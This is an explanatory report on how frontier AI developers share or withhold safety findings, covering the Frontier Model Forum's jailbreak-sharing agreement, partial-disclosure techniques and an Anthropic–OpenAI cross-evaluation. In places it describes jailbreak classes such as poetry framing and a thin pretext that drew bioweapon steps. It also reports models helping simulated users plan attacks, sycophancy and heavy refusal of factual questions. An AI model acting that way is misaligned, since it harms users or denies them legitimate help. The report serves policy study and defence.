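Outside evaluators, who test models for a developer, work under similar restrictions. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon agreed that they should have editorial independence. But according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, both companies were seeking strict control over evaluators' publications as recently as October 5. They feared that evaluators working inside one company would carry its secrets to another. The measures under discussion included barring evaluators from working at two developers at once and having company employees watch them work.

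Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but not whether it was a trade secret or a risk, and a person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that the two can overlap.

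Model weights need different protection from training methods. A 2024 study by the research organisation RAND proposed five security levels for weights, ranging from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states. A company can keep the weights on a few guarded machines and, because the file is enormous, make theft harder by limiting how much data can leave. Training methods are harder to guard this way, because an engineer can remember a method's main idea and take it to a new job.

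### The dispute over unpublished safety research

Critics object most when developers withhold safety research, since other developers could use it to make their own models safer. *On closed-door AI safety research* calls the practice "safety hoarding" when the motive is commercial. Its author collected accounts from current and former employees and was confident that leading companies keep some safety work internal, but much less sure of their reasons.

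Accounts conflict over how much of its safety research OpenAI publishes. Calvin French-Owen, who had worked there, wrote in July 2025 that many people at the company worked on safety and that most of their work went unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher at the company, said it published most of its research on threats to human survival, though he added that he might be unusually good at ignoring pressure. Steven Adler, a former employee, said he had met resistance to publishing such work on several projects. At Anthropic, a senior researcher described staff as "generally very free to publish things" but added that teams weigh a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it.

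A developer could have several commercial reasons to withhold its methods. Business customers pay for reliable models, so a company gains from being the only one that can stop a model from cheating on its tasks. If governments later tighten the rules, a company with unpublished methods can comply sooner than its rivals. A company might also hide a method that works but costs too much to use, since publishing it could lead people to ask why the company doesn't use it.

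People in the self-driving car industry whom researchers interviewed in 2025 saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage and were reluctant to share crash data. One called data "the new gold". AI developers, some of which sell themselves as the safe choice, are more like self-driving car companies than airlines.

When a developer keeps a safety method secret, others may release models that the method would have made safer. Several teams may also spend months solving the same problem, and outside researchers have to guess which questions the companies have already answered. Open work can help closed models too. *Position* (2025), which argues that developers should be required to release small models, counts more than 60 peer-reviewed studies that used versions of Meta's LLaMA to work on safety. It says that several of the resulting techniques later reached companies' proprietary models.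 This supports openness, but the count leaves out any harm done with the same weights.

Defenders of secrecy reply that some safety research makes models more capable or teaches people how to misuse them. Interpretability research, which examines a model's inner workings, can reveal ways to make the model more efficient. A paper on how testers got past a model's safeguards also shows attackers how to do it. A less familiar worry is that future models will train on published papers about AI misbehaviour and learn to predict that they will misbehave too. The essay accepts these as reasons for withholding some research, but doubts that the effect on training always outweighs the benefit of publishing.

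These objections don't all justify the same secrecy. Attackers could use a published jailbreak to do harm, but that is no reason to keep it from another developer whose model has the same flaw. A method that makes models more capable could speed up a race if rivals got it, but most attackers could not afford to train a model with it. A developer that cites danger should therefore be able to say who it wants to keep the finding from.

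Many papers also go unwritten for ordinary reasons. Writing takes time, staff have urgent work before a release, and small engineering improvements don't seem worth a paper. According to the essay, such reasons probably explain most unpublished safety research. Other developers still miss out on this research, but a company could address the problem by publishing short, rough notes instead of polished papers.

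Competitors sometimes publish safety work together. In July 2025, 40 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, warned that developers might lose the ability to follow their models' written reasoning (Nolan, 2025). The warning gave no company an advantage over the others, which probably made it easier to approve.

### A method on both sides of the line

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) shows why it is hard to separate safety methods from other methods. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version together in 2017. They wanted to teach AI systems goals that people can recognise but cannot easily write down.

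To use RLHF on a chatbot, a developer has the model write two answers to the same request and asks a person which is better. After many such choices, the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a score r that predicts them. In the usual formula, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

An answer that scores one point higher than another should be preferred about 73% of the time. The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher, while penalising it for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

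The procedure is the same whatever people reward. If they prefer a refusal when someone asks how to make a poison, the model learns to refuse, and if they prefer code that works, it learns to write better code. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large.

RLHF thus gave competitors more obedient models and much better products. It made chatbots practical, and *On closed-door AI safety research* notes that the profits then funded more work on capabilities. Even a developer with no interest in safety has a reason to adopt RLHF, because it improves the product. The precautions in the race models discussed earlier, by contrast, always slow a developer down.

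Because the method was public, outsiders could also study its flaws. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls training on feedback from people or AI systems the best publicly known approach in recent years, but warns that optimising for human approval can teach a model harmful behaviour, often subtly. For example, a model may learn to flatter, since people tend to like answers that agree with them.

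If OpenAI and DeepMind had kept RLHF secret, chatbots might have arrived later, but rivals' models might have been harder to control. The researchers could not have weighed those outcomes in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, and people still disagree about them.

### Four harmful information practices

Withholding a paper is one of several ways to keep people from learning about a risk. Ezell and Bucknall's *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* uses the history of the tobacco, drug and chemical industries to describe four practices that can hide risks from regulators, insurers, users and a company's own staff.

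A company can influence which research gets done. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found that only 4% of papers from five leading AI companies dealt with high-stakes topics such as persuasion, misinformation and medical use. Commercial incentives may have played a part, but the share for academic papers was only slightly higher, at 6%. Both groups may lack good ways to study these topics, and academics have little access to data on how people use the models.

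Information visibility is who can see a finding, inside or outside the company. DeepMind's embargoes and the limits on evaluators' reports both affect it.

A company can also influence how far people trust the evidence by choosing its own evaluators or changing the emphasis of a report. According to РБК-Украина's *Контроль вместо безопасности*, OpenAI altered the structure, tone and emphasis of a report on the Hugging Face attack and removed non-public information. The researchers said their main conclusions remained, so the edits may have done little harm.

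The fourth practice is to avoid acknowledging a risk at all. xAI's automated reply to the jailbreak report may be an example, but outsiders often can't tell whether a developer is doing this deliberately.

Ezell and Bucknall list seven kinds of remedy: better scientific oversight, changes to liability and immunity, risk assessment by outsiders, limits on confidentiality, protection for people who report risks, wider legal privileges, and compulsory experiments. Some of these would affect disclosure in opposite ways. Limits on confidentiality would force more disclosure, whereas a legal privilege could make a company more willing to investigate itself by keeping the investigation out of court.

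### What researchers have measured

No one outside the companies knows how much research they have withheld, so researchers have to start from what the companies published. Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, dated from January 2020 to March 2025, and classified 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. The companies contributed to 383 of those. The study reports that company publications declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind.

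The decline fits the scientists' accounts of stricter review, but it could also mean that researchers moved to product work or wrote fewer, larger papers. The count includes research posts on Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites but not their system cards, so a company that moved its safety findings from papers into system cards would appear to publish less.

A few withheld company papers could matter because other researchers clearly rely heavily on the work companies publish. After dividing credit among institutions, Strauss and colleagues found that the companies had published 1,527 papers with 119,845 citations, and the universities 3,578 papers with 78,858. That is about 78 citations per company paper and 22 per university paper, though companies may publish only their best work, which would raise their average.

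Delays are even less well documented. The six-month figure for DeepMind's embargo comes from a reported rule, not from an average of measured delays. Nobody has published a comparison of when companies finished their safety studies and when they released them. An auditor with access to internal records could make this comparison without revealing the papers' contents.

### Telling danger from profit

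A company that withholds findings mainly because they are dangerous would probably do so differently from one worried mainly about sales, and outsiders can sometimes see the difference.

| Observable sign | More likely if the motive is danger | More likely if the motive is profit |
|---|---|---|
| What the company removes | Details an attacker could use | The whole finding, or the parts that make its product look bad |
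| When the restriction ends | When a fix or defence is ready | After a product launch or a fixed period |
| Who hears in private | Anyone who can fix the problem | Nobody outside the company |
| How it treats good news | It reviews favourable and unfavourable findings alike | It publishes favourable findings sooner |
| Who can block publication | Staff who judge misuse | Staff responsible for products or publicity |

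According to Sherwood News, researchers told the Financial Times that DeepMind had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models, as well as work showing weaknesses in OpenAI's.

The evidence mostly suggests that Google restricted the work on its models for commercial reasons. An attacker learns little from a paper showing that one chatbot performs worse than another, unless it describes a specific weakness in a chatbot's safeguards. If the work fell under the six-month embargo, the restriction would end after six months whether or not any weakness had been fixed. Scientists at Google also said that the stricter rules existed to protect the company's competitive advantage.

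It is harder to tell why DeepMind withheld the work on OpenAI's models. A company that cared only about sales would have had a reason to publish it and embarrass a competitor. DeepMind might have held it back to protect users until OpenAI could fix the weaknesses, or to avoid provoking OpenAI into publishing similar work about Gemini. Evidence that DeepMind had privately warned OpenAI would suggest that it was protecting users. The people who described these decisions were mostly researchers, who would know that a reviewer had stopped a paper but might not know the real reason.

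## How does the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement work?

In March 2025, all members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), including Google DeepMind and OpenAI, signed an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. For example, a Google DeepMind researcher who finds a weakness in an OpenAI model now has a formal way to warn OpenAI in private. The agreement is voluntary, so neither company has to use it.

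Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in July 2023, partly to create trusted ways of exchanging safety information. According to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the FMF then spent about a year working with the companies' experts and lawyers on what the agreement should cover and what legal protection they needed. It also tried simpler exchanges, such as helping to notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on malicious users. The agreement also lets members share confidential findings.

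The FMF has not published the text of the agreement. Outsiders know about it only from four sources, all from the FMF itself: the announcement, a progress update in February 2026, the issue brief of May 2026, and executive director Chris Meserole's testimony to Congress in June.

### What members may share and how they may use it

The agreement covers three categories of information. The first is vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data. The second is threats, meaning attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it, along with information about possible attackers and their methods. The third is capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or to act on its own. The FMF says it designed the agreement to address risks to national security and public safety.

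These categories match three of the seven kinds of sensitive knowledge described at the start. The agreement does not cover training methods or model weights. It has no separate category for safety methods, though the FMF says members have exchanged "enhanced safety protocols". It also has no category for facts about incidents, but an incident often reveals a vulnerability or capability that fits one of the existing categories.

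The Frontier Model Forum's May brief lists nine purposes for which a company may use information it receives. The examples in the right-hand column do not come from the Forum.

| Permitted use | What a rival could do with a shared jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and intelligence | Build a profile of the people who use it |
| Safe development of models | Generate similar prompts and train its model to refuse them |
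| Incident response | Plan what to do if attackers start using it |
| Model evaluations | Add it to the tests for each new model |
| Safeguards | Train a classifier to block it |
| Safety research | Study why it works on several models |
| Safety guidance | Tighten internal rules on releasing models |
| Monitoring and detection | Watch for accounts that try it |
| Vulnerability assessments | Check its own products for the same flaw |

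Most of the FMF's descriptions also limit the use to safety or security. The wording on safety research is looser because it covers work that enables "independent capability and safety evaluations", and a company that measures capabilities also learns how it compares with its competitors.

### Following one jailbreak through the agreement

The FMF has not described how a finding moves from one company to another, so this example combines what it has documented with some inference. Suppose companies A and B are both members, and testers at A find a prompt that makes A's model explain how to attack a power station's control system. The prompt also works on B's model.

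A first decides whether to share the prompt. The FMF's documents show that A may refuse. They mention no duty to look for flaws and no deadline for sharing, so A can presumably also wait until it has fixed its own model.

Before sharing, A has to check that the finding fits one of the categories. The FMF gives jailbreaks as an example of the first category, and advanced cyber threats are among the dangers it set out to manage. A jailbreak that only makes a model swear would probably not qualify. The FMF hasn't explained who makes this check, but A's safety staff and lawyers probably do it together, because a report may contain more than the prompt. If criminals have already used the prompt, for example, the report may include their account details, which are threat indicators and would fall into the second category.

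Next, A would submit the jailbreak through the FMF. The FMF has documented that it built a legal and technical system for secure, confidential exchange, and that members have shared collections of jailbreaks through it. A would probably send the exact prompt, because B could not test its own model without it. Outsiders don't know whether the prompt would go only to B or to all the other members. Sending it to all of them would make a leak more likely. The FMF says it brings together the teams that build technical solutions, which suggests that the prompt would at least go to specialists.

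B would also need to know how urgent the problem is. In its post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic wrote that developers had no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity. Its own draft scale has five levels, each intended to be several times more serious than the last. Assessors may raise the level they calculate but may not lower it. In November 2026 the FMF proposed a system that resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rank ordinary software flaws. Ferreira reports that it grades a jailbreak by the capabilities it unlocks, its scope and how easily someone can deploy it. With a grade, B could quickly decide whether to take engineers off other work. The FMF hasn't said whether members will attach grades to the findings they share.

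B may then use the prompt for any of the nine documented purposes. B would probably start by trying the prompt on its own models and training a classifier on variations of it. Nothing the FMF has published requires B to fix the flaw or tell A whether it has. In nuclear power, by contrast, INPO checks that plants have acted on its most important recommendations.

The agreement bars every use outside the nine it permits. The FMF gives no examples of barred uses, but some seem clear. B's sales staff could not tell customers that A's model is easy to break, and B's product team could not use A's report to plan a competing feature. It is less clear whether the agreement bars commercial gains that result from a permitted use. For example, training B's model to refuse the prompt might also make it better at following instructions, which would benefit B commercially, much as RLHF benefited developers.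 A could not detect this from outside, and the FMF hasn't explained what happens to a member that breaks the rules.

The limits on use apply to recipients. A presumably remains free to publish its own discovery or take it to a government.

### What the FMF says members have achieved

The Frontier Model Forum said in its February 2026 update that members had shared information in the categories the agreement covers, and that this had supported their efforts to make their models safer. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance on how models should respond to dual-use prompts about biology and computer security, and datasets for testing those responses. In May it said the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

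These claims are plausible, because a collection of working jailbreaks would help any developer test a model. But the FMF gave no figures and no example of an improvement. Outsiders can't tell how many jailbreaks the six companies exchanged, or whether one company supplied nearly all of them. The number of organisations that contributed to the government's indicator-sharing service is public, but the FMF has released nothing comparable.

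The FMF also plans to extend the exchange. In February it said it would try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers, and would build further channels to governments and others where needed. It also wanted to distribute safety tools too sensitive to publish. In May it was still working on the expansion. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three public updates between March 2025 and May 2026, and in the last the FMF promised to say more over the coming months.

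Admitting the developers with the weakest safeguards would help most. But they may have few discoveries to offer in return, and the existing members would have to trust more companies not to leak what they share.

If government officials could read everything in the channel, members might stop using it for their most serious findings. Meserole (2026) says in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* that many developers already have their own voluntary arrangements with the US government. He asked for clear rules on when the public could obtain information that companies had voluntarily given to agencies.

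### Sharing information about distillation

The clearest reported use of the channel is against adversarial distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a rival's outputs without permission. In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies had begun sharing information through the FMF to detect such copying, identify who was responsible and stop it. OpenAI confirmed it was taking part. Google, Anthropic and the FMF declined to comment.

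This use fits the agreement's second category if the companies treat a breach of their terms of service as unauthorised access. Sharing information could plausibly help, because someone copying a model needs a very large number of answers and may collect them from several companies. Each company might then see only part of the pattern.

Meserole told Congress that distillation is a safety risk because it can transfer a model's capabilities without its safeguards, and anyone can misuse the new model if the copier releases it openly. The companies also have a strong commercial motive for stopping it. According to a person familiar with the findings, US officials estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American AI companies billions of dollars in annual profit. The nine permitted uses are supposed to serve only safety and security, but blocking a copier also protects the companies' sales.

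Sharing information about distillation is also easier than sharing most safety findings. When Anthropic tells OpenAI about a network of accounts that is copying both companies' models, it gives up little advantage and weakens a competitor of both. The April report is therefore good evidence that the channel works when members face a common rival, but weak evidence that a member would use it to reveal an embarrassing flaw in its own model.

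The danger is hard to measure. Hindustan Times noted that the three companies had not shown how much Chinese developers' progress relied on distillation, though the companies said the volume of requests could indicate how common the attempts were.

Even here, the companies withheld some information because they were unsure what antitrust guidance allowed. The FMF says its system ensures antitrust compliance. Both may be true if the companies' lawyers approve sharing jailbreaks more readily than sharing information about competitors. In June, Meserole asked the government for clearer guidance on antitrust and export control law, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

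### The channel during the summer's incidents

A week after Meserole's testimony, Amazon's discovery of the Fable 5 jailbreak tested relations between Amazon and Anthropic, both FMF members. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon notified Anthropic promptly, a point Axios had left open. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on a call scheduled to discuss something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. The account of the calls comes from two people familiar with Amazon, who may have wanted to present the company favourably.

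Amazon could have warned Anthropic by emailing its security team, so the warning is not evidence that either company used the FMF's channel. Using the channel probably wouldn't have prevented the export order, because the limits on use would have applied to Anthropic as the recipient, and Amazon would still have been free to discuss its own finding with officials.

A common severity scale might have helped more. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking the questions an ordinary defender would ask, and that the government's response seemed out of proportion to the report. Officials evidently judged the danger differently. If Amazon, Anthropic and the government had all accepted a scale beforehand, they could have argued about specific scores, though they might still have disagreed.

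Anthropic's decision to consult Moussouris also raises the question of who else may see material shared under the agreement. The FMF has published a list of permitted purposes, but not a list of the people a recipient may show the material to. A member that receives a jailbreak through the channel may need an outside expert to judge it, and each expert is another person who could leak it.

Information about the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic discovered in July could have fallen under the category for capabilities of concern, which includes model autonomy. In its May brief, the FMF had also argued that voluntary sharing suits near misses and early warning signs better than compulsory reporting does. It is unknown whether OpenAI or Anthropic told other members through the channel, or how soon.

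### Criticism and the case for a narrow agreement

The FMF has not published the agreement, so outsiders cannot check whether its public summaries leave out exceptions or whether members accepted penalties for misusing information. Participation is voluntary, so a company can choose not to share what it knows. The agreement also does not cover non-members such as SpaceXAI (formerly xAI).

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to share jailbreak data and defences routinely and to publish how much they use the channel. They also point out that many developers make it difficult for outsiders to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. Google's reason is that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this because some methods can block a whole class of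 jailbreaks after training on a few examples. A member that doesn't collect jailbreaks from outside researchers will have fewer to share with its competitors.

The same two critics propose an independent clearing house for the longer term. It would accept reports from users and outside researchers, grade them by a common standard, and notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time. Everyone would keep the finding private for a limited period while the developers fixed the flaw. The clearing house would then publish how often each model had been broken, how badly, and how long the fixes took. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988.

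Such a body could warn developers that do not belong to the FMF. The public could also use its statistics to see whether sharing led to faster fixes. But attackers would want to steal its large collection of working jailbreaks. Notifying governments at the same time as developers could lead to another order like the one on Fable 5 before the developer could repair the model.

The Frontier Model Forum defends its narrower approach mostly on practical grounds. If companies sent everything that might be relevant, the people who fix jailbreaks would have to search through material of little use to them. The Forum argues that a vague mandate can also keep important findings from reaching the right people, because nobody has the job of receiving them. Precise categories should make the exchange more useful, which gives companies a reason to continue. Meserole added that strengthening existing channels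 would be faster than creating new institutions. He may be right, but he has an interest in that conclusion because he runs one of those channels.

The FMF has strong reasons to keep the findings themselves confidential. An attacker could use a jailbreak prompt immediately, and a company is less likely to admit a weakness if its customers will read about it. These reasons do not explain why the FMF also keeps the agreement's text and overall figures private. Because the FMF has only six members, monthly figures might let outsiders guess which company had found a problem. An annual total, or the median time members took to fix a shared flaw, would reveal much less.

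Outside ratings do not fill this gap. The Summer 2026 index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades developers with help from an expert panel, examined how companies handle responsible disclosure and rewards for finding flaws. These practices fall under risk assessment, a category in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. The grades mainly reflect how well companies test their models and involve outsiders, so they are not a good measure of sharing with competitors. Meta's low grade does suggest that belonging to the FMF does not guarantee good practice in a closely related area.

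### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a second organisation, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that they were discussing a standards body before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for coordination on September 12, 2026. On September 15, OpenAI confirmed that the companies were working on one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, told reporters that day that OpenAI's safety work with the two competitors had been under way for several weeks (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026).

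The companies modelled their plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. FINRA works under the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency that can overrule it. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) describes the AI companies' proposed body as having no government oversight.

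The companies had originally wanted federal involvement. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that this plan stalled because a draft executive order lacked support inside the Trump administration. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) puts more weight on public opposition from the heads of Meta and Nvidia, and reports that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government stepped in further.

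Unlike the FMF, which exchanges findings, the Authority would support outside testing of models before release, specify how developers should carry out their existing safety promises, and certify independent auditors. It would also write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. The planners have not decided whether the Authority should test models itself, which would overlap with the work of the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

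Common rules for disclosing incidents would improve on the FMF's agreement, which lets each company decide whether to disclose anything. Their value would depend on details that the companies have not made public, including which events count, how soon a developer must report them and who may read the reports. If reports went only to the Authority, a rival with the same faulty test set-up might still not hear about the problem. The Authority would also need a way to deal with a company that failed to report, and Stan notes that the planners have not set out its enforcement powers.

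Membership is also undecided. 李 reports that the first round of evaluations will probably not cover Meta and many developers of open models, though the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that the Authority's definition of a frontier model could become a barrier to competitors, especially those that publish their models' weights. Someone who had worked with the FMF doubted that the new body would solve much, because companies and policymakers sometimes create organisations mainly to answer public concern.

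Most of these details come from The Information's anonymous sources, and Stan notes that The Next Web had not verified them. The companies hoped to launch the Authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. OpenAI's statement on September 15 confirmed only that work was under way. As of early December 2026, the Authority is therefore best described as a plan, with no established role yet in disclosing incidents.

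The separate White House accord is further along. On December 3, officials met the six companies that had signed it, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to set up internal teams and hire external auditors by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. These commitments cover how each company monitors its own models, and none of the published milestones requires a company to tell its competitors about an incident.

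## How can part of a finding be shared without the dangerous part?

A developer that finds a jailbreak can share part of the finding without sending a rival the whole prompt. It can describe the problem in less detail, limit who sees the description, check without naming anyone whether a rival has encountered the same attacker, or let outsiders examine a model and report only their conclusions. All of these methods give the recipient less than the full finding, and sometimes too little to fix the problem.

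### Leaving out detail

Suppose testers at one company discover that several companies' models give instructions for making a chemical weapon when the request is written as a poem. The testers could tell the other companies at four levels of detail.

| What the testers send | What the recipient learns | What stays hidden | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning that safeguards against chemical weapons have a hole | The subject and the urgency | The method | The recipient may not find the hole, or may not believe a competitor |
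| The class of weakness: poetry gets past the guardrails | Where to look | The poems that work best | Anyone who hears it can write a poem |
| A test set of poems asking for mildly harmful things, such as how to pick a lock | How often its own model gives in | The weapon requests and the answers | The recipient may train its model to refuse those poems and no others |
| A full working example | Everything, including how dangerous the answer is | Nothing | A leak gives attackers a working method |

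The dangerous part differs from one finding to the next. Naming the class of weakness reveals most of the poetry jailbreak, whereas someone who knew only that the strings of text researchers found in 2023 existed would still have had to search for one. The omitted part may also be what defenders need, as it was in the H5N1 papers.

Redaction is easiest when readers need to know only that something happened. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) includes a conversation in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 explained how to prepare a biological weapon to a simulated user who claimed to be doing a government security assessment. The paper replaces the instructions with a note that the model gave five steps, so readers learn that a thin excuse was enough to get the instructions, but not how to make the weapon. The weapon's name is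 also removed from the conversation, but the paper's introduction to the conversation mentions anthrax. Such slips are easy to make in a long document, and this one probably did no harm because the steps were the dangerous part.

A developer can also delay publishing the details until they are less dangerous. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company described some flaws that maintainers had already fixed. For many others, it published only a cryptographic hash of the details and promised to release them after a fix.

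A hash is a string of characters that a computer calculates from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from a good hash to an unknown text. When Anthropic publishes a description, anyone can hash it, compare the result with the hash published in April, and confirm that the company had written the description by then. Hooke's anagram served the same purpose. But a published hash proves only that Anthropic knew something. It doesn't help anyone fix the flaw, so somebody still has to tell the maintainers privately.

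### Labels and limits on use

A sender can instead share the full finding and restrict what the recipient does with it. In computer security, the usual method is the Traffic Light Protocol, the set of colour labels that ISACs use. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the protocol.

Version 1.0 of FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* required recipients to get the source's explicit permission before sharing information more widely than its label allowed. The current version, 2.0, has red, amber and green labels, as well as AMBER+STRICT, which unlike plain AMBER bars recipients from telling their clients, and CLEAR, which allows sharing with anyone.

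The labels work only if everybody reads them the same way. FIRST issued a consolidated version in 2016 because people were interpreting the colours differently, according to TF-CSIRT, a European network of response teams.

Two of the definitions could easily cause problems for an AI developer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell AI models to a vast number of businesses, so a jailbreak marked AMBER could spread widely before anyone broke a rule. A developer might also mark a finding GREEN, which limits it to a community, and mean only the other frontier developers. But according to *Traffic Light Protocol*, a set of notes on version 2.0, if the developer doesn't define "community", recipients should assume that it means everyone in cybersecurity and defence.

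Limits on use, such as the nine purposes the Frontier Model Forum permits, restrict what recipients may do with knowledge rather than who may see it. They are hard to enforce because an engineer who has read how a rival's classifier works can't forget it when designing the next product.

### Matching without disclosure

Two developers investigating an attack may need to know only whether the same attacker has accounts with both of them. They can find out by comparing hashes.

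In December 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of hashes, or digital fingerprints, of terrorist propaganda. An industry body, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, now runs it. A company that removes a terrorist video adds the video's hash to the database and doesn't have to circulate the video itself. Other companies hash what their users upload and look for matches. A match means that another company objected to the same video, and each company then decides under its own rules whether to remove it.

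An ordinary hash would miss a slightly cropped copy, so the companies also use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when a picture changes slightly. But perceptual hashes can produce false matches. Outsiders can't tell from a list of hashes what the database contains, so if one company wrongly adds a news report, the others may remove it too.

Hashing hides a video because nobody could guess its exact contents, but it doesn't hide an internet address. The older and still common type of address has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values, and a gaming graphics card can calculate billions of hashes a second. A rival that receives a list of hashed addresses can hash every possible address within seconds and see which ones match. There are far more possible email addresses, but the rival can start with its own customers' addresses and with lists that criminals have leaked. The two companies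 could mix a secret password into each address before hashing it, which would stop outsiders but not the rival, because it needs the password to make the comparison.

A technique called private set intersection solves this problem. In one common version, each company scrambles its entries with its own secret number. Suppose developers A and B each have a list of three suspicious accounts, and one account, max, is on both lists. They use a public rule to turn each account name into a number and keep only the remainder after dividing by 101. A's secret number is 3 and B's is 7.

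| Account | On whose list | Starting number | After the owner's secret | After both secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ivy | A | 5 | 24 | 16 |
| max | A | 12 | 11 | 29 |
| zoe | A | 30 | 33 | 96 |
| max | B | 12 | 38 | 29 |
| leo | B | 21 | 82 | 9 |
| amy | B | 47 | 64 | 49 |

A raises each of its numbers to the power of 3. For max, 12³ is 1,728, which leaves a remainder of 11. A sends 24, 11 and 33 to B, which raises them to the power of 7 and returns 16, 29 and 96 in the same order. B raises its own numbers to the power of 7 and sends A the results, 38, 82 and 64. A raises these to the power of 3 and gets 29, 9 and 49. The same account ends up as the same number on both lists because (x³)⁷ and (x⁷)³ are both x²¹.

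A sees 29 on both lists. It is second among the numbers B returned, so A knows the shared account is max and can tell B. A also sees 9 and 49 but can't tell that they stand for leo and amy. A would need B's secret to check a guess. With numbers this small, A could find the secret by trying every possibility, so real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long or an equivalent. Each company learns how many accounts the other suspects, but nothing else about the ones they don't share.

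The method still relies on each company listing only customers it suspects. A could add 10,000 of its ordinary customers to its list and learn which of them B suspects, so the companies would need to limit the lists' length or have someone check them. An attacker can also avoid a match by signing up to each company with a different email address, though payment cards would be harder to change. A match doesn't show why either company was suspicious, so both may have misjudged the same innocent person. Google released free software for a version of the technique in 2019, but the Frontier Model Forum hasn't said whether its members use anything similar.

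### Testing a rival's model

A company can also let a rival use its model without explaining how the model works. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. They accessed the models through the same connections as customers' software, so neither company saw the other's weights or training methods. Each relaxed some of the filters around its own models that would have blocked the tests. To avoid major misunderstandings, they compared results before publishing them on August 27.

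Anthropic tested four OpenAI models alongside two of its own, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. For the largest test, an AI agent based on Claude played the users and invented the situations in more than 1,000 long conversations. Claude then scored the other models' behaviour, usually without being told which model it was judging. Bowman and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users with tasks such as planning a terrorist attack, in most cases after a simple direct request. Overall, OpenAI's o3 did as well as or better than Anthropic's models. Every model except o3 was sometimes sycophantic, agreeing with or praising users too readily.

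OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were better than its own at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override those instructions, but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more and made more mistakes. Each company published some results that favoured its competitor, which makes the exercise more credible than a company's tests of its own products.

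Both companies warned against using the results for exact comparisons. Anthropic had built its tests for Claude, and the unfamiliar format for using software tools led GPT-4o and o3 to make clear errors in about 6% of transcripts. OpenAI reused some attacks its testers had developed against its own models, so it could have missed weaknesses specific to Claude. Anthropic also couldn't run tests that needed access to a model's private reasoning. The exercise couldn't have kept a dangerous model from being released, because customers were already using all six.

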